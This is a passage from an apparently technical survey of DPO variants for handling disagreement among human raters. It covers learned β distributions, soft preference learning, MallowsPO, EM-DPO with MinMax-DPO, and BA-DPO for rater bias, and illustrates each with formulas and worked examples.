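The appendix gives different win rates for what appear to be the same settings. In it, DPO reaches 58.7% on PRISM with Pythia, which shrinks Gamma's lead from 11.2 points to 5.3, and the LogNormal version does worse than DPO on HH-RLHF with Pythia (65.3% against 69.6%). A LogNormal distribution with fixed parameters reached 63.5% on PRISM with Pythia, within the 61.0 to 65.0% range of the learned ones, so learning the distribution may matter less than having one. The comparison with DPO is also slightly uneven, because the starting distributions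 have an average β of 0.12 and DPO uses 0.1.

On PRISM with Pythia, neither version lowered the average preference margin of any group of raters, whether grouped by age, gender, education, employment or type of conversation. This is weak evidence that minorities benefit, because the loss favours larger margins anyway, as the 69 nats for a 9–1 split show. Margins could rise in every group even if the model ranked no more pairs correctly. Ranking accuracy for each group would have been a better test.

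### Does the learned variance measure disagreement?

Imai and colleagues propose using the variance of β to measure how much preferences vary in a dataset. Across several base models, the variance was generally highest on Community Alignment, lower on PRISM and lowest on HH-RLHF. One might expect this order, since Community Alignment has the most raters and HH-RLHF has by far the fewest.

But the variance also depends on the mean. Halving every β divides the variance by four, even though the relative differences between comparisons stay the same. Since the mean also fell on HH-RLHF, the standard deviation divided by the mean would be a fairer measure.

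The variance can also fail entirely to reflect disagreement. If raters split evenly on every pair, the best gain is zero, every β predicts 50%, and the data contain no information about how β varies. The variance could therefore take any value for a dataset in which half the people firmly want direct answers and half firmly want cautious ones.

A more general obstacle is that anonymous votes don't show how preferences vary between people. Suppose 80% of people prefer the direct painkiller answer by a reward difference of 1.09, and 20% prefer the cautious one by 5.04. The direct answer then gets 60% of the votes, the same share as if everyone preferred it by 0.41. Yet preferences vary widely in the first population and not at all in the second, and the average reward favours the cautious answer in the first and the direct answer in the second. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*,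 Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that no method can learn the average reward across kinds of people from anonymous comparisons. Pooling many pairs helps to identify β's distribution only if the gains are known, and MixDPO estimates the gains at the same time.

The learned variance is probably best understood as describing how well one fixed β fits a dataset. Researchers could test whether it measures disagreement by taking the Community Alignment prompts that many people judged and checking whether training on the more divisive ones produces a wider distribution.

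### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

Soft preference learning, the method Slocum and colleagues proposed against the amplification of majorities, addresses proportion. It starts from the fact that the KL penalty contains two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi_\theta)$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is high when the model writes answers that the reference model finds improbable. The entropy $H(\pi_\theta)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. RLHF and DPO multiply both by β, so a developer who lowers β to let the model move away from its reference also lowers the reward for variety. Soft preference learning gives the entropy its own weight, λ:

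$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \lambda H(\pi_\theta) - \beta H(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

With two answers, if a share $\alpha_y$ of raters prefers answer $y$, the best possible model satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\,\alpha_y^{1/\lambda}$$

Setting λ = β gives ordinary DPO. At λ = 1 the shares enter unchanged, so the model reproduces them if the reference model is neutral. These are the probabilities of the direct painkiller answer after a 6–4 vote, at β = 0.1:

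| λ | Reference finds both equally likely | Reference favours caution by 5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (DPO) | 98% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 48% |

In the last column, the direct answer never becomes more probable than the cautious one. Raising λ brings all the probabilities closer together but doesn't change their order, so the idealised ranking accuracy is the same for every λ. Someone who measured only ranking accuracy would see no benefit from a perfectly trained version of this method.

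The method also has a direct form that trains on pairs without a reward model. With δ as the preference margin and $c$ as the reference model's initial error, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\lambda\delta + \beta c)$$

This has the same form as the loss Chen and colleagues used to vary the influence of the reference model. Their factor γ corresponds to $\beta/\lambda$, and λ replaces β as the overall multiplier. A λ above β therefore weakens the reference model's influence relative to the new labels. Those experiments with Pythia are a reason to check writing quality as λ rises.

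Slocum and colleagues compared soft preference learning with DPO by training Mistral 7B Instruct on HH-RLHF and having it write 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They measured quality in three ways, including win rate and a reward model's score, and variety in three ways, including how often the replies contradicted each other. In all nine combinations of a quality measure and a variety measure, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with more random word choice. Against DPO with more careful sampling rules, it was best in six of the nine. Quality fell at high λ, though the text never became mostly nonsense.

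Ordinary random sampling does worse than soft preference learning because it raises the chance of an odd word at every step, and one odd word can garble the rest of the answer. Soft preference learning flattens the probabilities of whole answers, so a good answer stays more probable than a garbled one.

The extra variety had practical uses. On hard school-level maths problems, 84 attempts were enough to match DPO's results with 128. On multiple-choice questions, setting λ somewhat above β made the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely than it had before preference training, without reducing accuracy.

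The formula relates how often the model gives an answer to how many raters prefer it, but none of these experiments compared the two. The best settings had λ well below 1, so in practice the method reduces the amplification of majorities but does not remove it. It can preserve the split among raters only if the data record that split, so majority labels are not enough.

Even exact shares may not be what people want, because the formula preserves shares between pairs of answers. In Town X, where every pair of answers splits the raters evenly, the ideal model at λ = 1 gives each answer a third of the time, including the cautious answer, which is nobody's first choice there.

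### MallowsPO's dispersion index

People nearly all agree about the answer to "1 + 1 = ?" and disagree about the best American city to live in. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, build this into the loss with a dispersion index φ(x) between 0 and 1 for each prompt. The name comes from Mallows' ranking model, in which rankings become exponentially rarer the further they are from a central one:

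$$P(\text{ranking}) \propto \phi^{\,d}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the central ranking. A φ near 0 means that almost everyone gives the central ranking, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally common. One way of measuring the distance leads to a small change to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(-2\log\phi(x)\,\beta g\big)$$

At φ = 0.61, the objective is ordinary DPO. At φ = 0.9, the multiplier on $\beta g$ is 0.21, so training has only a weak effect on the pair at first. At φ = 0.3, the multiplier is 2.4.

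The multiplier does the same job as dividing by Khorasani and colleagues' noise scale $q(x)$, so it adjusts for the strength of a preference and does not help preserve the minority's. If the raters split 6–4 in favour of the direct answer and the multiplier is 0.7, the ideal gain is 5.8 nats instead of 4.1. With a neutral reference model, the ideal model then favours the direct answer by 330 to 1 instead of 58 to 1. The loss treats the votes as noisy evidence of a real preference for the direct answer, and the ideal model follows that preference.

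The index also contains no information from raters. Chen, Zhao and colleagues estimate it from the entropy of the starting model's next-token predictions along the two recorded answers, then scale the multipliers to average 1 over the dataset. In simulations where the Mallows model generated the preferences, the estimate tracked the true dispersion. But entropy can be high because there are many ways to phrase one opinion, and it can be low on a question that divides people because the model's internet training text mostly gave one side. Researchers could check the estimate directly against MultiPref, which has four votes per pair.

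GPT-4 judged this version better than DPO 57.7% of the time for Pythia 2.8B models trained on HH-RLHF at β = 0.1, and by smaller margins on two other datasets. With Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 42.6% to 43.1%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. Adding the index to SimPO raised the win rate more, from 50.0% to 51.9%. Chen, Zhao and colleagues say they have not yet explored why the method outperforms DPO.

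A second version counts the pairs of answers that two rankings put in opposite orders, which replaces σ with a different curve. In a toy problem with five options and only 16 comparisons, it kept some probability on several good options, while DPO settled on one. This is closer to preserving variety, but the toy problem had no prompts, so it did not use the dispersion index.

### Finding groups of raters

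None of these methods handles direction, meaning people who want opposite things. Shirali and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example about summaries. A third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones:

| Reward | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

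The average reward is highest for short and long summaries. DPO ranks answers by how often they beat an alternative drawn at random from the dataset, and the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, DPO's ideal model writes medium summaries 36% of the time, compared with 2% for a model trained on the true average reward. DPO's ranking can also change with the mix of answers in the dataset, even with unlimited data.

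Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, infer the groups from the votes and train a separate model for each. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with $K$ copies of the model and alternates between two steps. It first estimates the probability that rater $i$ belongs to group $k$:

$$\rho_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of rater } i)}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(\text{choice } j \text{ of rater } i)}$$

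Here $\eta_k$ is the group's current share of all raters and $P_k$ is the prediction of the group's model. The method then trains each model on all the comparisons, weighted by these probabilities, and updates the shares. Suppose two groups are equally large, and the first group's model gives a direct answer an 80% chance of being chosen while the second's gives it 20%. One vote for a direct answer makes it 80% likely that the rater belongs to the first group. Four such votes out of five make it 98% likely.

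The method therefore needs several comparisons from each rater and a record of who made them. Choices among three answers identify the groups better than choices between two. The method fully addresses differences in the direction of preferences, because each group's model can rank the answers in its own order, but someone still has to decide which model a new user gets.

The one independent test showed that the groups can be hard to recover. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, ran their own implementation on votes from 60 simulated raters in three classes of 20. It put 54 to 58 of the 60 raters in one of the three inferred groups. This was a difficult case, because the classes agreed on one of the two attributes that mattered and the model had only half a billion parameters. Another implementation might also do better.

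### Protecting the worst-off group

When a developer can release only one model and doesn't know who is using it, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the group models with a second algorithm, MinMax-DPO. It minimises the largest regret of any group, where regret is what the group loses by not having its own model:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]$$

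Here, $\pi_k$ is the group's own model and $r_k$ is its reward. In practice, the algorithm trains on weighted preference pairs for a few batches, computes each group's regret, raises the weights of the groups with the most regret, and repeats.

Suppose one group prefers direct answers by 1 and another prefers cautious ones by 3, and each group's own model always gives its favourite. If the shared model gives direct answers with probability $p$, the groups' regrets relative to their own models are $1-p$ and $3p$, respectively. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the larger regret is smallest at $p = 0.25$, where both are 0.75. This result is the same whether the cautious group is 40% of the population or 1%, because the method protects each group's preference while deliberately ignoring its size. It is therefore important not to mistake a few careless raters for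 a group.

Shirali and colleagues object to a related rule, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group instead of minimising its regret. Votes depend only on the differences between a group's rewards, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the predicted votes. But it can change which answer the rule selects. If the first group's rewards for the direct and cautious answers are 2 and 0 and the second group's are 0 and 1, adding 5 to the first group's rewards leads the rule to select the cautious answer, while adding 5 to the second group's leads it to select the direct one. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the only rules that score each answer separately and avoid this problem are weighted averages of the groups' rewards.

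Regret avoids the objection because the added constant appears in both terms and cancels. But regret still depends on the scale of the rewards. Rewards inferred from votes are larger for people who choose consistently, so a group that cares just as much but answers less consistently will seem to have less regret and get less protection.

Shirali and colleagues prefer the average, but their results show how hard it is to train for directly, even when one person from every group votes on each pair. In the same two-group example, one group prefers the direct answer by a reward difference of 1, and the other prefers the cautious answer by 3. Both representatives choose the direct answer 3.5% of the time and the cautious one 25.6% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these rates is −2, which equals the sum of the two differences (1 − 3), so the average can be calculated from unanimous votes.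 The remaining 71% of pairs are split. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss that trains the model directly can use split votes and still guarantee the correct result with enough data. With many groups, almost every vote is split. Their alternative is to train a reward model for each group first, which takes more resources. A less demanding option is to correct DPO approximately, which requires only a second comparison from each rater.

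### Bias or a legitimate preference?

Sometimes developers want to remove a preference that raters share. Raters may favour long answers, Markdown formatting, or a signature with a certain kind of name. BA-DPO, from Ferrara and colleagues, gives rater $k$ a bias $b_k$ towards an attribute that the developer names in advance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BA\text{-}DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta g + b_k a)$$

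The variable $a$ is 1 if only the preferred answer has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rater has a bias of 1 towards long answers. At the start of training, a pair has a weight of 0.27 in the gradient if this rater chose the longer answer, and 0.73 if they chose the shorter one. The second weight is larger because a choice against the bias is better evidence of quality.

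Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes can show how biased raters are relative to each other, but not how biased they are overall. If two raters have biases of 1.5 and 0.5 towards long answers, their votes look the same as if long answers really were better by 1 and the biases were 0.5 and −0.5. At β = 0.1, attributing that 1 to the reward instead of the biases multiplies the trained model's odds of giving a long answer over an equivalent short one by about 22,000.

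In practice, the training dynamics determine whether the biases or the model absorbs the raters' common preference. The biases start at zero and the model starts at the reference. A single shared bias learns fast enough to absorb the common preference before the model does, so the trained model keeps roughly the reference model's rate of the attribute, unless the developer chooses another target. With a separate bias for each of 60 raters and no shared one, the average bias would learn 60 times more slowly.

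To test BA-DPO on known biases, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to UltraFeedback answers and simulated raters who favoured some names. In a small Qwen model, DPO raised the probability of a name coded as a woman's from 50% to 96%, while BA-DPO raised it to about 55%. Across two models and two attributes, BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift. With MultiPref's real raters, DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase.

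BA-DPO estimated individual bias accurately, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 between the estimates and the planted values. The estimates made almost no difference to the trained model, because it has no information about which rater it is answering. The method models differences in direction between raters along one attribute, but the trained model's answers don't preserve them.

The same loss would be just as effective at stopping a model from learning a preference worth keeping. If a developer declared "suggests asking a pharmacist" as the attribute, BA-DPO would treat any shared wish for such advice as a bias and keep the model giving it as often as it did before. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge this and call the choice of attribute a normative decision that should involve the people it affects.

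Experiments can narrow the question. If researchers change only the name under an answer and raters change their minds, the name caused the change, and few people would defend it as a reason to prefer medical advice. The effect of length is harder to assess because longer answers usually contain more information. Researchers could test whether raters reward length itself by adding sentences that add no information, but raters could still disagree about how much detail a person with a headache wants to read.
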